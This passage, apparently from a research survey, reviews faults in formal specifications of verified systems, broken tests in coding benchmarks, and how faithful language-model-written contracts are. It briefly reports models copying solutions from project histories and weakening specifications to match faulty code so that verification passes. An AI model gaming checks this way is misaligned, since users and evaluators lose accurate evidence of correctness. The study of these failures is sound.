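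When a function's contract is too weak for a caller's proof, as in the Dafny guide's `Abs` example, the model has to strengthen the contract and prove that the function meets it. This problem doesn't arise with single functions, but in a repository it may affect many of them, so a guard that freezes every contract would block legitimate changes. The guard has to keep the user's own contracts fixed and let the model change the internal ones.

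There is little direct evidence, and it is not very encouraging. Tan built Dalek-Bench, a set of Lean tasks from the verification of a Rust cryptography library, and calls the first results weak. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) describes a workflow for larger programs that turns an algorithm's description into a verified implementation, but the workflow still relies on human supervision.

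Ma and colleagues report much better results on SWE-Proof, which is based on issues from real Python projects. For each issue, the benchmark has a small separate program that models the behaviour the fix requires, with a contract for Nagini, a Python verifier. The median contract is 117 lines long, compared with 16 in DafnyBench. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote verified code for 97.3% of the held-out tasks, and the trained Qwen model did so for 100%. Without the helper model, Qwen's rate was 87.5%.

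The proofs cover the separate program, not the project's code. To connect the two, the researchers also asked the agent for a patch to the repository and ran the project's own tests on it. Before training, the agent completed the proof for 76.1% of the issues but fixed only 59.6%, so in at least 16% of cases it had a valid proof of the required behaviour and a patch that failed the tests. Training raised the share of issues fixed to 72.5%, but it also rewarded patches directly for passing tests, so the improvement may not have come from proving the behaviour.

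## How often are expert-written specifications and tests wrong?

Specialists write faulty specifications too, though nobody has measured how often. Most of the evidence comes from two studies of systems whose developers had already completed a proof. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems, and *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues) examined six others. Together they found 12 faults in the specifications, with at least one in every system except Verdi. The best evidence on tests comes from two audits of coding benchmarks. One found flaws in 59% of a selected group of tasks, and the other judged about 30% of tasks to be broken.

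### Four kinds of specification fault

Goldweber and colleagues call a specification too weak if it allows unwanted behaviour and too strong if it rules out wanted behaviour. Lahiri calls the first kind incomplete and the second unsound.

They found a weak specification in the AWS Encryption SDK, Amazon's library for encrypting data. The postconditions of its top-level `Encrypt` and `Decrypt` methods covered only part of a complicated result. A version of `Encrypt` that returned a single zero byte for every message would still have passed verification. The library's code appeared to be correct, but a model asked to write `Encrypt` from this specification could have produced the zero-byte version.

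A specification that is too strong usually makes the proof fail, but the proof of QBFT passed despite this flaw. QBFT is a protocol that lets the computers in an Ethereum network agree on new blocks of transactions even if some of the computers are hostile, so its proof needs a description of what an attacker can do. A real attacker can copy a signature out of any message it receives, but the specification allowed this only for some types of message. Restricting the attacker in this way made the proof easier.

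When the researchers removed the restriction, the safety proof failed, and they constructed a sequence of events that broke the protocol's main guarantee. The sequence relied on a second fault, which let the attacker use honest computers' signatures that it had never received. No real attacker could do that without breaking the cryptography. The first fault had hidden the second by restricting the attacker too much to exploit it.

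In January 2022, the company Notional Finance found that one of its smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer funds on a blockchain, allowed the same funds to be spent twice. The company had deployed the contract with a proof, but part of the specification was vacuous, so a faulty program could pass. Goldweber and colleagues note that manual inspection had missed it.

Fonseca and colleagues found a vacuous check in Chapar, a verified data store, that shows how small the mistake can be. An example program was meant to check that anyone who can see a post announcing a photo can also see the photo. In simplified form:

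```
post = get("Post")
if post == "Uploaded":
    photo = get("Photo")
    assert post != ""      # should be: assert photo != ""
```

The program reaches the assertion only when `post` is "Uploaded", so the assertion can never fail, even if the photo is missing.

A specification can also rest on a false description of the surrounding system. The C compiler CompCert has a proof that the code it produces behaves like the original program, and the proof relies on a formal description of the processor's instructions. On PowerPC processors, the instruction that reserves memory for a function call stores the size in a 16-bit field, which holds numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. Silva and colleagues note that CompCert's description did not limit the width of this field. For a function that needed a lot of memory, CompCert could therefore produce an instruction with the out-of-range value −44,432 even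 though the proof held.

The damage was small because the assembler, a separate program that turns instructions into binary code, rejected such values, as CompCert's developers had assumed it would. The user got an error message instead of a program that misbehaved. The case also shows that the four kinds overlap, since Goldweber and colleagues class it as underspecification, meaning that the description of the processor allowed too much.

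### Sixteen faults in three verified systems

Fonseca and colleagues studied three systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers so that the service keeps running if one fails. The protocols that keep the copies consistent are notoriously hard to implement. IronFleet's developers proved their implementation correct in Dafny, and the developers of Verdi and Chapar used the proof assistant Coq. Each system has between 20,000 and 54,000 lines of code and proof.

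The researchers found 16 faults by reading the code and specifications and by running the servers under conditions that real networks and disks can produce, such as duplicated messages and interrupted writes.

| System | Specification | Verification tools | Unverified connecting code | Proved protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Verdi | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Chapar | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
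| Total | 2 | 3 | 11 | 0 |

The shim layer is the code that connects the proved part of a system to the network and the disk. Five of its 11 faults involved communication, three involved the disk, and three involved limits on resources such as memory. Nine of the 11 could make a server crash or hang.

Most of these faults occurred because the connecting code didn't satisfy an assumption in the proof. Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicated update could overwrite a newer value with an older one. Verdi's recovery code assumed that a crash never interrupts a write to disk. It also erased its old backup before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data.

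Fonseca and colleagues describe such assumptions as a low-level specification, so counting every broken assumption as a specification fault would give 13 faults instead of two. Chapar's developers replied, correctly, that their guarantee holds if the network behaves as the proof assumes, but that doesn't help a user whose network duplicates messages.

The faults in IronFleet's verification tools were harder to notice because they could make a failed check look like a success. The release included incompatible libraries that crashed the prover, Z3. Dafny printed its usual summary, with no errors, and then a message about the crash. IronFleet's build tool stopped reading after the summary, so it accepted every program, even one that asserted `false`.

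The researchers found no faults in the proved protocols, although they looked specifically for them during a search of more than eight months. A year of bug reports for four unverified systems in real use included 12 protocol faults, at least one in each system. The comparison is loose, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users to report problems. Still, it suggests that the proofs prevented a kind of mistake that experienced developers continue to make.

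One of the 11 connecting-code faults caused a crash inside a function generated from proved code. If a Verdi server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function called itself so many times that it ran out of stack memory. The proof covered the function's result but not its memory use, so the function met its specification but could still crash the server.

### The server that could process a request twice

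IronFleet's specification was faulty because it didn't require a server to ignore requests it had already processed. A server could therefore meet the specification and still add 2 to a counter when a client asked it to add 1, if the network delivered the request twice. IronFleet's code did ignore repeated requests, by keeping a sequence number for each client.

Fonseca and colleagues disabled the check for duplicates by changing seven lines, and the program still verified. They also combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proved in Dafny that a single request could leave the counter at any value. This confirmed that the gap was in the specification and was not a result of their code changes.

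IronFleet's developers agreed that the specification did not guarantee that each request takes effect exactly once, but they didn't consider this a bug. They said they had known about it, and that the application running on the servers could remove duplicates itself. The disagreement was partly about the meaning of "linearizability", the property that IronFleet set out to prove, which is roughly that a group of servers behaves like a single server that handles one request at a time. Only the researchers expected this property to exclude duplicates. The developers eventually added a comment to the code to explain what the specification leaves out.

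The count of two specification faults therefore includes one that the specification's authors dispute. The risk to users is the same whether or not it counts as a fault, because someone who reads "proved linearizable" may rely on a guarantee that nobody proved.

The published server worked correctly because its developers understood duplicates and handled them, although the specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues point out that a proved component returns a wrong result only if the program has a mistake and a second mistake, in the specification or verifier, hides it. This protection is weaker when a model writes the program from the specification alone, because its code may not reflect what the developers knew. The model might also remove the check for duplicates while simplifying the code, and the verifier would still accept the program.

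### Ten more faults in six Dafny systems

Goldweber and colleagues looked only for faults in specifications. They checked automatically for results that the postconditions leave unrestricted, used small proofs about specific inputs and outputs, and applied the mutation technique that strengthens a specification and reruns the proof.

| System | What it does | Faults | Something the specification wrongly allowed |
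|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Encryption SDK | Encrypts data | 2 | Returning one zero byte for any message |
| QBFT | Reaches agreement on new blocks | 3 | An attacker using signatures it never received |
| TrueSat | Solves logic problems | 2 | Building a formula without using the input |
| Eth2.0 | Formally specifies an Ethereum protocol | 1 | Arbitrary values in parts of a result |
| Distributed Validator | Lets several computers do one Ethereum validator's job | 1 | An attacker creating votes too freely |
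| daisy-nfsd | Serves files over a network | 1 | Always returning an error |

The systems' developers confirmed all ten faults, including one in daisy-nfsd that its developers already knew about. A file server must be able to return an error, for instance when the disk is full, so its specification has to permit errors. The daisy-nfsd specification permits them without defining when they are justified, so a server that refuses every request would still satisfy it.

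Most of the ten faults made a specification too weak, as one would expect in systems whose proofs had already passed. In several of them, the method returned an object with many fields, and the postconditions covered only some of those fields.

For QBFT and the Distributed Validator, the mutation tests found weaknesses only in the description of the environment, such as the network and the attacker, and not in the main safety properties. A likely reason is that readers concentrate on the property the system is meant to guarantee and pay less attention to the pages of assumptions behind it.

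The faults were not especially hard to find. The researchers were not experts in these systems, yet they found the fault in daisy-nfsd in one to two hours, including the time they needed to understand the code. Although all six systems had faults, we can't infer an error rate for specifications in general, because each system has many contracts and the study doesn't report what share of them are faulty.

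### Testing programs that already have a proof

The researchers who exposed CompCert's missing width limit generated random C programs, compiled them with 11 compilers, and compared the results. Fonseca and colleagues report that this work found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert. Six of the 11 made CompCert produce code that gave wrong results, and all six were in a part of the compiler its developers had not verified. The testers found no such errors in CompCert's proved optimisation steps, although every other compiler they tested had errors at that stage.

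A recent case in kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* has the same pattern. The author tried to break lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. The author first removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI agent testing the code wouldn't know it was verified. The agent then fuzzed the library, which means it ran the code on huge numbers of generated inputs and watched for crashes. After about 105.8 million runs, it had found two faults, and a 156-byte ZIP file could trigger both.

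The first was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes of data, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes. A malicious file could set n to 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits. The sum then wrapped around to 23, so the program reserved 23 bytes and could write far past the end of them. Lean (2026) lists a fix in the release notes for version 4.29.1, from 14 April.

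The second fault was in lean-zip's own code for reading archives. It used the size given in the file without checking it, tried to reserve that much memory, and crashed. The library's developers had proved no theorems about this code.

Neither fault contradicted anything proved about lean-zip. One of its main theorems covers any data d smaller than one gigabyte:

decompress(compress(d)) = d

The malicious files never went through the compressor, so this theorem doesn't apply to them. It is also a weak specification of compression on its own, because a compressor and decompressor that both return their input unchanged would satisfy it. Other theorems in the project cover the compressed format.

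The fuzzing is limited evidence that the proved code is correct, because the agent looked for crashes and memory errors and would probably have missed a wrong output that caused neither. Lean also prevents many memory errors even without proofs. Still, the fuzzing reported on kirancodes.me found no memory errors in the verified code, whereas compression libraries in C have had them for decades.

The proof checker can also be wrong. Openwall (2026) described a Lean bug that let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed another bogus proof that Lean displayed as checked.

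### Tests that reject correct programs

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from real Python projects. A model receives a project's code and a report of a problem, and its fix must pass the tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. OpenAI released it in August 2024 to remove faulty tasks from an earlier benchmark, so people had already screened the tests once.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these tasks. At least 82 (59.4%) had serious flaws, mostly tests that reject correct solutions. According to a news summary, Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026), 35.5% of the audited tasks depended on specific function names that the task description didn't give, and 18.8% checked for features unrelated to the reported problem.

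Suppose a project's developers fixed a bug by adding a function called `clean_path`, and their test calls it by that name. A model that writes the same function but names it `normalise_path` fails the test, so the test is unsound in Lahiri's sense. A model can pass reliably only if it has had access to the original fix, and OpenAI's audit found signs that models had been trained on some of these fixes.

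OpenAI audited tasks that models often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Tests that reject correct solutions cause failures, so they were bound to be common in that group. If none of the other 362 tasks had flaws, the rate for the full benchmark would be 16.4%. The real rate is probably higher, but the audit doesn't show by how much.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too, using models' attempts and failures to flag suspicious tasks. It judged about 30% of the benchmark to be broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes the faulty tasks as too strict, too vague or misleading.

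Models can pass some broken tasks. The best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen to 80.3%. If about 30% of those tasks are broken, the models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. They may have guessed a missing detail or benefited from a test that was too weak. Some may also have copied the answer. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had caught models taking solutions from the projects' version histories.

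### Why these rates are not comparable

These figures don't show whether experts make mistakes more often in tests than in specifications, because they count different things. The audits found at least one serious flaw in 30% to 60% of tasks, while the studies of verified systems found a handful of faults but give no total from which to calculate a rate.

Dividing the number of faults by a total chosen afterwards doesn't produce comparable error rates. Amaral and colleagues found five weak specifications in their manual check of Dafny programs, which they report as one for every 241 lines of code. Fonseca and colleagues' results for distributed systems work out to one specification fault for every 54,000 lines. This doesn't mean the distributed systems' specifications are more than 200 times better, because their line counts include long proofs and unverified code, and the two groups searched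 in different ways.

The studies also tend to find specifications that are too weak but tests that are too strict. When a specification is too strong, the proof usually fails and the author corrects it before anyone else sees it, so most faulty published specifications are too weak. A test that is too strict passes on the program it was written for and fails only when someone submits a different correct program. Benchmarks expose these tests because they collect thousands of such programs from models.

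Weak tests are harder to spot in an audit of failures, because they let wrong programs pass. They are also common. When Liu and colleagues added more tests to HumanEval, many programs that had passed turned out to be wrong. Neither of OpenAI's figures properly measures how common weak tests are, although they are the closest equivalent to most of the specification faults.

SWE-bench also uses tests for a purpose their developers never intended. A developer who writes a test for a fix knows the names in the code and has no reason to allow for others. The test becomes faulty when a benchmark uses it to judge programs by someone who has read only the problem report. IronFleet's specification, in contrast, was used as its developers intended. A contract that mentioned internal names or data structures would cause the same problem if a benchmark reused it this way.

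## How faithful are the specifications that models write?

Specialists write specifications slowly and still get some of them wrong. Models can write thousands, but a specification only helps if it is faithful, meaning both sound and complete in Lahiri's sense. How faithful it appears depends heavily on whether researchers compare it with tests, a reference program or a reference contract. In one experiment, 87% of GPT-5's postconditions agreed with the tests, but only 13% still held when a verification tool tried other inputs.

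In an early study, nl2postcond (2024), Endres and colleagues asked models to turn a function's English description into a postcondition. Prasetya and colleagues report that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and StarChat failed to write a correct one for about 39% of the HumanEval programs. The models had to fit each postcondition into a single Python assertion, which may have made the task harder.

### Where tests and a verifier disagree

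*Beyond Postconditions* gave newer models the nl2postcond prompt and a second prompt that asked for a full contract, including preconditions. The models saw each function's signature and description but not its code, and wrote ten specifications per prompt for each of the 164 problems in HumanEval+. The researchers ran the specifications on the benchmark's tests, then checked each one against a correct reference program using CrossHair, a tool that searches for inputs that make a Python assertion fail. They called a specification sound if CrossHair found no violation within 60 seconds.

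| Model | Agrees with tests: postcondition only | Agrees with tests: full contract | Sound: postcondition only | Sound: full contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6% | 89.0% | 13.0% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4o | 75.9% | 80.5% | 13.4% | 72.8% |
| CodeQwen 2.5 | 59.1% | 73.6% | 11.5% | 66.7% |

A specification counted as sound only if it fit the reference program and excluded every invalid input. For example, one function returns the largest prime factor of n, and its author assumes that n is greater than 1 and not prime. The nl2postcond prompt produced an assertion that the result divides n and has no smaller divisor except 1. The reference program passes this assertion on all the tests, which use only valid inputs. But CrossHair also tries the invalid input n = 1 and reports a bug, even though the program is correct.

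The nl2postcond prompt never asked for preconditions, and between 76% and 82% of the specifications it produced failed because they allowed an invalid input. The 13% is therefore a poor measure of the postconditions themselves. When the researchers added the correct precondition to every specification, 71% to 84% of the postconditions from the contract prompt were sound, and the share from the nl2postcond prompt was only about ten points lower.

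Asking for preconditions reduced the share of specifications that allowed invalid inputs to between 10% and 12%. This matters to a developer who has to read every alarm, because specifications that allow invalid inputs can raise alarms about them. For example, one faulty program converted a time on the 24-hour clock into the angles of a clock's hands, and went wrong from noon onwards. With GPT-5's contract, CrossHair reported the time 12:00:00, which exposes the mistake. With GPT-5's postcondition alone, it reported −1 hours, −1 minutes and −1 seconds, for which the program has no defined behaviour.

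The study included 31 such mistakes from introductory programs, 19 of which CrossHair could find with the reference contracts. CrossHair found 14 with each model's contracts but only 3 to 5 with postconditions alone. This advantage disappeared with Pynguin, a tool that generates test inputs. Pynguin found 7 or 8 mistakes with contracts and 6 to 9 with postconditions, and it spent much of its time on the code that checks the preconditions.

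The scoring counts any disagreement with the reference program as the model's error, which isn't always fair. One description specified an approximate square root r of c that is precise up to a tolerance eps. With either prompt, models wrote contracts requiring |r² − c| to be less than eps. For c = 2 and eps = 0.25, the reference program returns 1.5, whose square is off by exactly 0.25. The contract rejects this result, which reveals that someone has to decide whether the description or the program is wrong.

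### Contracts that accept too much

Sound postconditions are easy to write if they rule out very little. Prasetya and colleagues describe earlier work in which two small models wrote partial postconditions, such as "the result is not empty", and 99% were sound. The assertion about prime factors is also too weak. It accepts 1 for every n, because 1 divides every number and has no smaller divisors.

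*Beyond Postconditions* tests models' contracts against wrong programs written by ChatGPT, typically about 55 per task. Only 13% to 30% of the contracts were both sound and strong enough for CrossHair to expose every wrong program. CrossHair missed some bugs that the contracts could have exposed, because the figure rose to between 18% and 40% when the researchers supplied inputs known to trigger the bugs. Even so, the models wrote contracts that were true of the right program more often than contracts that excluded all the wrong ones.

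Prasetya and colleagues set models the harder task of writing full preconditions and postconditions, which could be ordinary Python functions instead of single assertions. They gave 24 models the 40 tasks adapted from HumanEval, with a few example inputs and outputs, and asked each model ten times. Many tasks changed the original problem. One asked for the numbers in a list that have a digit divisible by k, with the digit 0 always counting as divisible.

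No model formalised every task correctly. Models did better on preconditions than on postconditions, as expected, since the preconditions in this set are mostly short. Commercial models did better than open ones, and their wrong answers were often nearly right. These wrong answers tended slightly towards rejecting correct outputs. For example, a postcondition for the largest number in a list would reject −2, the correct answer for [−5, −2, −10], if it also required the result to be at least 0. Open models more often wrote functions that crashed or didn't return true or false.

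The measured success rate again depended on the tests. The researchers wrote 603 tests for the postconditions by hand, which covered every branch of the reference programs. They then generated 1,662 more, partly from mutants, and these exposed wrong postconditions that had passed the handwritten tests. The models in this study, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are well behind the best models of 2026.

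### Writing from the requirement, the code or both

In those two studies, models wrote specifications from a description. A developer who already has a program might also give the model the code. Having the code makes a proof easier to complete, but the model may then copy what the code does into the specification instead of what the user intended.

In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared these sources using 1,403 C programs that people had submitted to programming contests, 500 of them correct. Three models wrote specifications in ACSL, a contract language for C, and the researchers used the verifier Frama-C to try to prove that the programs met them. The table gives the share of correct programs that Frama-C verified.

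| Model | Code only | Requirement and code | Requirement and function signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 36.6% | 25.2% | 10.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 16.8% | 15.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 14.8% | 14.6% | 8.2% |
| All three | 22.7% | 18.5% | 9.3% |

Specifications written from the code alone verified most often, though GPT-5.5 accounts for nearly all of their advantage over those written from both sources. A model that hasn't seen the code can't write invariants for its loops, so the proof usually fails even if the contract is right. The low rates in the last column therefore don't mean that the postconditions were bad.

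One task shows why the requirement can make a proof harder. A rhombus of order 1 is a single cell, and each higher order adds every cell that shares a side with the previous shape. For order n, the program returns 2n(n−1) + 1, the number of cells. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 wrote a postcondition requiring the result to equal that formula, and Frama-C proved it immediately. GPT-5.5 also allowed n to go up to 32,768, the largest value for which the result fits in a 32-bit integer.

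When GPT-5.5 also had the requirement, it defined the count step by step, starting from 1 and adding 4(n−1) cells at order n. Frama-C couldn't prove that this matches the formula, because the proof needs induction. The second contract would still be far more useful for checking the program. If the programmer had written n+1 instead of n−1, a contract copied from the code would contain the same mistake and still verify.

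Likewise, the faulty square root loop, which uses < instead of ≤, meets the incorrect contract r² < x ≤ (r+1)² for positive x. A reader might easily mistake this contract for the correct one.

Wang, Chen and colleagues didn't test code-only specifications on faulty programs, so their study doesn't show how often a model copies a fault when it has nothing else to go on. They did give the models 903 faulty programs together with the requirement, without mentioning that the code was wrong. A faithful specification should make verification fail here. Adding up the three models' results gives 2,709 specifications:

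| Result on a faulty program | Specifications |
|---|---|
| Invalid syntax | 979 |
| Program rejected, specification judged correct | 676 |
| Program rejected, specification judged wrong | 368 |
| Program accepted, specification judged to follow the faulty code | 111 |
| Program accepted, specification judged too weak | 74 |
| Could not be classified | 501 |

Only a quarter of the specifications were judged correct. Frama-C accepted the faulty program in 185 cases (about 7%), and most of the specifications in those cases seemed to follow the code.

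The split between copying and weakness is less certain than the total. An automatic procedure sorted the specifications by whether they stopped the faulty program during test runs. A specification that described the fault exactly would never stop the program, so the procedure would class it as weak. However, when people sorted a sample of 150 specifications by hand, they also found more that copied the code (48) than were too weak (27).

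Frama-C verified few programs, whether correct or faulty. When the specifications were written from the requirement and the code, it accepted 18.5% of the correct programs and 7% of the faulty ones, so a correct program was only about 2.7 times as likely to pass. Among programs with no branches or loops, it accepted 60% of the correct ones and 28% of the faulty ones. Among those with nested loops, it accepted about 1% or less of each. Many unfaithful specifications seem to have failed to verify because the proofs were difficult, so better provers could accept more faulty programs.

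The researchers tried to separate the two sources by having the model work out the preconditions and postconditions from the requirement before giving it the code, but this made little difference. Adding rounds of repair with Frama-C's feedback helped more, raising the share of correct specifications for faulty programs from 25% to 29%. But GPT-5.5 did best after the first round and then got worse. An error message means that the code and specification disagree, and a model that treats the code as correct will change the specification.

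Wang, Chen and colleagues also tested HoarePrompt, which asks a model to describe the program's state in English at each step and then judge whether the program meets the requirement. With GPT-5.5, it accepted 87.5% of correct programs and 6.4% of faulty ones. The formal specifications accepted 25.2% of correct programs and 3.7% of faulty ones. Acceptance by HoarePrompt was therefore both more common and stronger evidence of correctness, although it comes with no proof.

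### Comparing a model's contract with a reference

A verifier can also compare two contracts without using the program. In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had models write contracts and proofs for 762 short Rust functions that already had reference contracts. They used five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Reasoner, in four workflows. Verus accepted 7,134 of the 13,716 results, and 7,081 of those were usable for the comparison.

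Suppose the reference contract has precondition P₀ and postcondition Q₀, and the model's has P and Q. The two contracts are equivalent if Verus can prove four implications. The last column shows how often each proof failed among the 3,765 accepted results with at least one failure.

| Implication | What a failure suggests about the model's contract | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| P₀ ⇒ P | It excludes inputs that the reference allows | 16% |
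| P ⇒ P₀ | It allows inputs that the reference excludes | 51% |
| Q ⇒ Q₀ | It allows outputs that the reference forbids | 47% |
| Q₀ ⇒ Q | It forbids outputs that the reference allows | 54% |

For example, one function returns a shortest list from a collection of lists. A model's contract required the result to have the minimum length but didn't require it to come from the collection. For the lists [1,2] and [3], the contract would accept [9]. The third implication fails, although the program is correct and Verus accepted it.

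Wang, Jiang and colleagues combined this comparison with two other checks. One looked for vacuous contracts, and the other ran each contract on correct outputs, wrong outputs and invalid inputs. Only 42.3% of the accepted contracts passed all three. The other 57.7% weren't necessarily wrong, because a failed proof doesn't establish a real difference. Verus proved about 47% of the accepted contracts equivalent to the reference. About 24% failed a test case or were proved vacuous, which is much stronger evidence of a fault than a failed proof. The remaining contracts, more than a quarter, are unsettled.

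Acceptance rates were also a poor guide to which model wrote better contracts. Within one workflow, Verus's acceptance rate was 24 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-Reasoner than for Llama 4 Maverick, but there was no clear difference in how often the two models' contracts matched the reference.

Test cases alone missed many differences between contracts and the reference. Of the contracts that passed every available case, Verus proved only 63% equivalent to the reference. To find out what the cases missed, the researchers took contracts that matched the reference and made 943 changes whose effect they could confirm. The cases detected 82% of the changes. In one task, no case detected the deletion of the condition N > 0, because every invalid input also violated the condition that the array have length N.

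The cases detected none of the 72 changes that made a postcondition too strict. All the correct outputs came from the reference program, and Verus had proved that a program with the same behaviour met the stricter postcondition. The test that accepts only the task order A, B, C, D can go unnoticed for the same reason.

The comparison is only as reliable as the reference contract. In 42.5% of the results with a failed implication, Verus had proved that the model's contract was at least as strong as the reference. In these cases, the model's contract may require something the user doesn't need, or the reference may leave something out. The researchers picked 61 suspicious references for review and identified 36 probable faults.

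One reference, for a function that returns the smallest element of an array, didn't require the result to be in the array. Eleven contracts from five models did require it, and the comparison counted all of them as mismatches. After the researchers repaired the reference, ten of the eleven were equivalent to it. The researchers selected the 61 references because these looked suspicious, so 36 out of 61 is not an error rate for the whole benchmark.

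### Verified programs without a postcondition

Only 104 of the 7,081 accepted Verus results failed the check for vacuous contracts. Missing postconditions were far more common in Vempaty and colleagues' reproduction of a system that Li and colleagues designed in 2025. The difference probably comes more from the system's instructions than from the models.

In Li and colleagues' system, a model translates an English request into Dafny, Dafny verifies the program, and a compiler turns it into Python. Vempaty and colleagues ran the system with Claude Opus 4.7 ten times on each problem in three benchmarks. The second and third rows of the table are shares of the accepted programs.

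| Measure | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny accepts the program | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| It has a postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | about 11% |
| A postcondition uses a separately defined predicate or function | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

For the programs without a postcondition, Dafny still checked such things as whether the program terminates and stays within the bounds of its arrays.

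The system did record the intended results as example tests, written as a list of Dafny `expect` statements. For the integer square root, one test might be that the input 8 should give 2. Dafny assumes these statements during verification and checks them only when the program runs, so the proof doesn't cover them. Of the 9,448 accepted LiveCodeBench programs that the researchers could run on the benchmark's tests, only 62% passed.

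The model copied the pattern of the example in the prompt, which had `expect` statements but no postcondition and came unchanged from Li and colleagues' paper. Vempaty and colleagues don't blame the model or the system's designers for this. The 5.3% therefore doesn't measure how well Claude Opus 4.7 can write postconditions. It shows that an acceptance rate means little unless someone also reports what the verifier had to prove.

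The 1.9% needs even more care. It comes from an automatic check that a postcondition mentions at least one predicate or function defined in a separate specification file. This rule suits systems that keep the specification and the program apart, but it takes no account of what the condition means. Here are two postconditions for the integer square root:

```
// Rejected: names no separate predicate
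ensures r * r <= x && (r + 1) * (r + 1) > x

// Accepted, although the predicate is always true
ensures IsRoot(x, r)

predicate IsRoot(x: int, r: int) { true }
```

The first is the full contract, but only the second passes, even though it constrains nothing. The programs that make up the difference between 1.9% and 5.3% had postconditions written directly in the program, and some of those may have been good. The stronger result is that 94.7% had no postcondition.

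Programs with a postcondition also passed the tests 6.5 to 14 percentage points less often than those without. This doesn't show that writing postconditions made the code worse. The model wrote them more often on the harder benchmarks, and may also have written them more often for the harder problems within each benchmark.

### Getting the code, contract and proof right together

A system that starts from an English request has to produce a correct program, a faithful specification and a proof that the program meets the specification. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) measured these abilities separately on 189 tasks in Lean. With one attempt at each task, OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6%, a sound and complete specification for 52.3%, and a successful proof for 4.9%.

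At least two of the researchers reviewed every task. The tests for specifications include wrong outputs chosen to check particular clauses. For example, one task is to remove the element at a given position from an array. Removing the element at position 2 of [1,2,3,4,5], counting from 0, should give [1,2,4,5]. A specification has to reject [1,2,4], which is too short, [2,2,4,5], which changes an element before the removed one, and [1,2,4,4], which changes an element after it.

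Multiplying these rates wouldn't reliably show how often o3 would succeed at all three, because tasks that are hard in one respect may be hard in the others too. The proof rate is also dated. Up to 64 rounds of feedback from Lean had already raised it to 20.1% in 2025, and later models are much better at proofs in Dafny. This progress doesn't automatically make specifications more faithful, because a verifier's feedback can help a model fix a proof but doesn't show what the user meant.

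VeriContest, a 2026 benchmark of 946 Rust programming problems, gives credit only when a model meets all four requirements that Vempaty and colleagues describe: the code is correct, the proof succeeds, the precondition is equivalent to the reference, and the postcondition accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones. To test the postcondition, the benchmark turns it into an executable check and runs it on examples. On 687 of the problems, GPT-5.5 met all four requirements 5.51% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so 1.88% of the time with a single attempt.

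Vempaty and colleagues report 7.79% for their own system, VCG, which also uses Claude Opus 4.7. VCG divides the work among seven agents, repairs failed proofs, and requires every postcondition to pass the check for a separately defined predicate. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison with the other two figures isn't controlled, because VCG could make repairs and the budgets differed. An independent test would also be more convincing than one by VCG's developers.

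Their results for VCG still show where verified programs fail. Each program below came with a proof of every component and had already passed the examples in the problem description.

| Benchmark | Verified programs | Failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP-Rust | 1,080 | 124 (11.5%) |
| VeriContest, 687 problems | 1,545 | 229 (14.8%) |

Weak or mistaken contracts probably explain many of these failures, but the study doesn't separate this cause from others. The translation from Dafny to Rust might have changed the program's behaviour, the program might have run out of time or memory, or the tests might be wrong.

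Hidden tests also miss unfaithful contracts when the program itself is correct. On VeriContest, 1,316 of VCG's verified programs passed the hidden tests, but only 535 (41%) also met the benchmark's requirements for the precondition and postcondition. Some of the other 781 contracts may differ from the reference in ways that no user would mind.

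## What lies between example tests and full proof?

Checking a contract against a program's actual outputs can catch mistakes without a proof. The program can check its own contract whenever it runs, or a testing tool can check a property on thousands of generated inputs. A tool can also compare the program's outputs with those of a simpler model that someone has proved correct. These methods usually take less work than a proof, but none of them covers every input.

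### Contracts that run with the program

In Eiffel, a method that withdraws money from an account could have the precondition `amount <= balance` and the postcondition `balance = old balance - amount`, where `old balance` is the balance before the call. When another object calls the method with checking switched on, four things happen:

1. The program evaluates the class invariant and the precondition. If the precondition fails, the caller is at fault.
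2. It saves the value of `old balance`, because the method is about to change the balance.
3. It runs the method.
4. It evaluates the postcondition and the invariant. If either fails, the method is at fault.

An invariant that fails in step 1 is harder to trace, because the object was already inconsistent before the call. The failure may also be a false alarm. *What Good Are Strong Specifications?* (Polikarpova, Furia and colleagues, 2012) describes a binary tree whose invariant requires every child's parent to link back to it. To remove a child, the code first clears the parent's link to the child, then calls a method on the child to clear its link to the parent. The invariant is false when that call starts, although the method is about to repair it. The researchers added an annotation that postpones the check in such cases.

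Python has only plain assertions, but they are enough for the integer square root:

```python
def isqrt(x):
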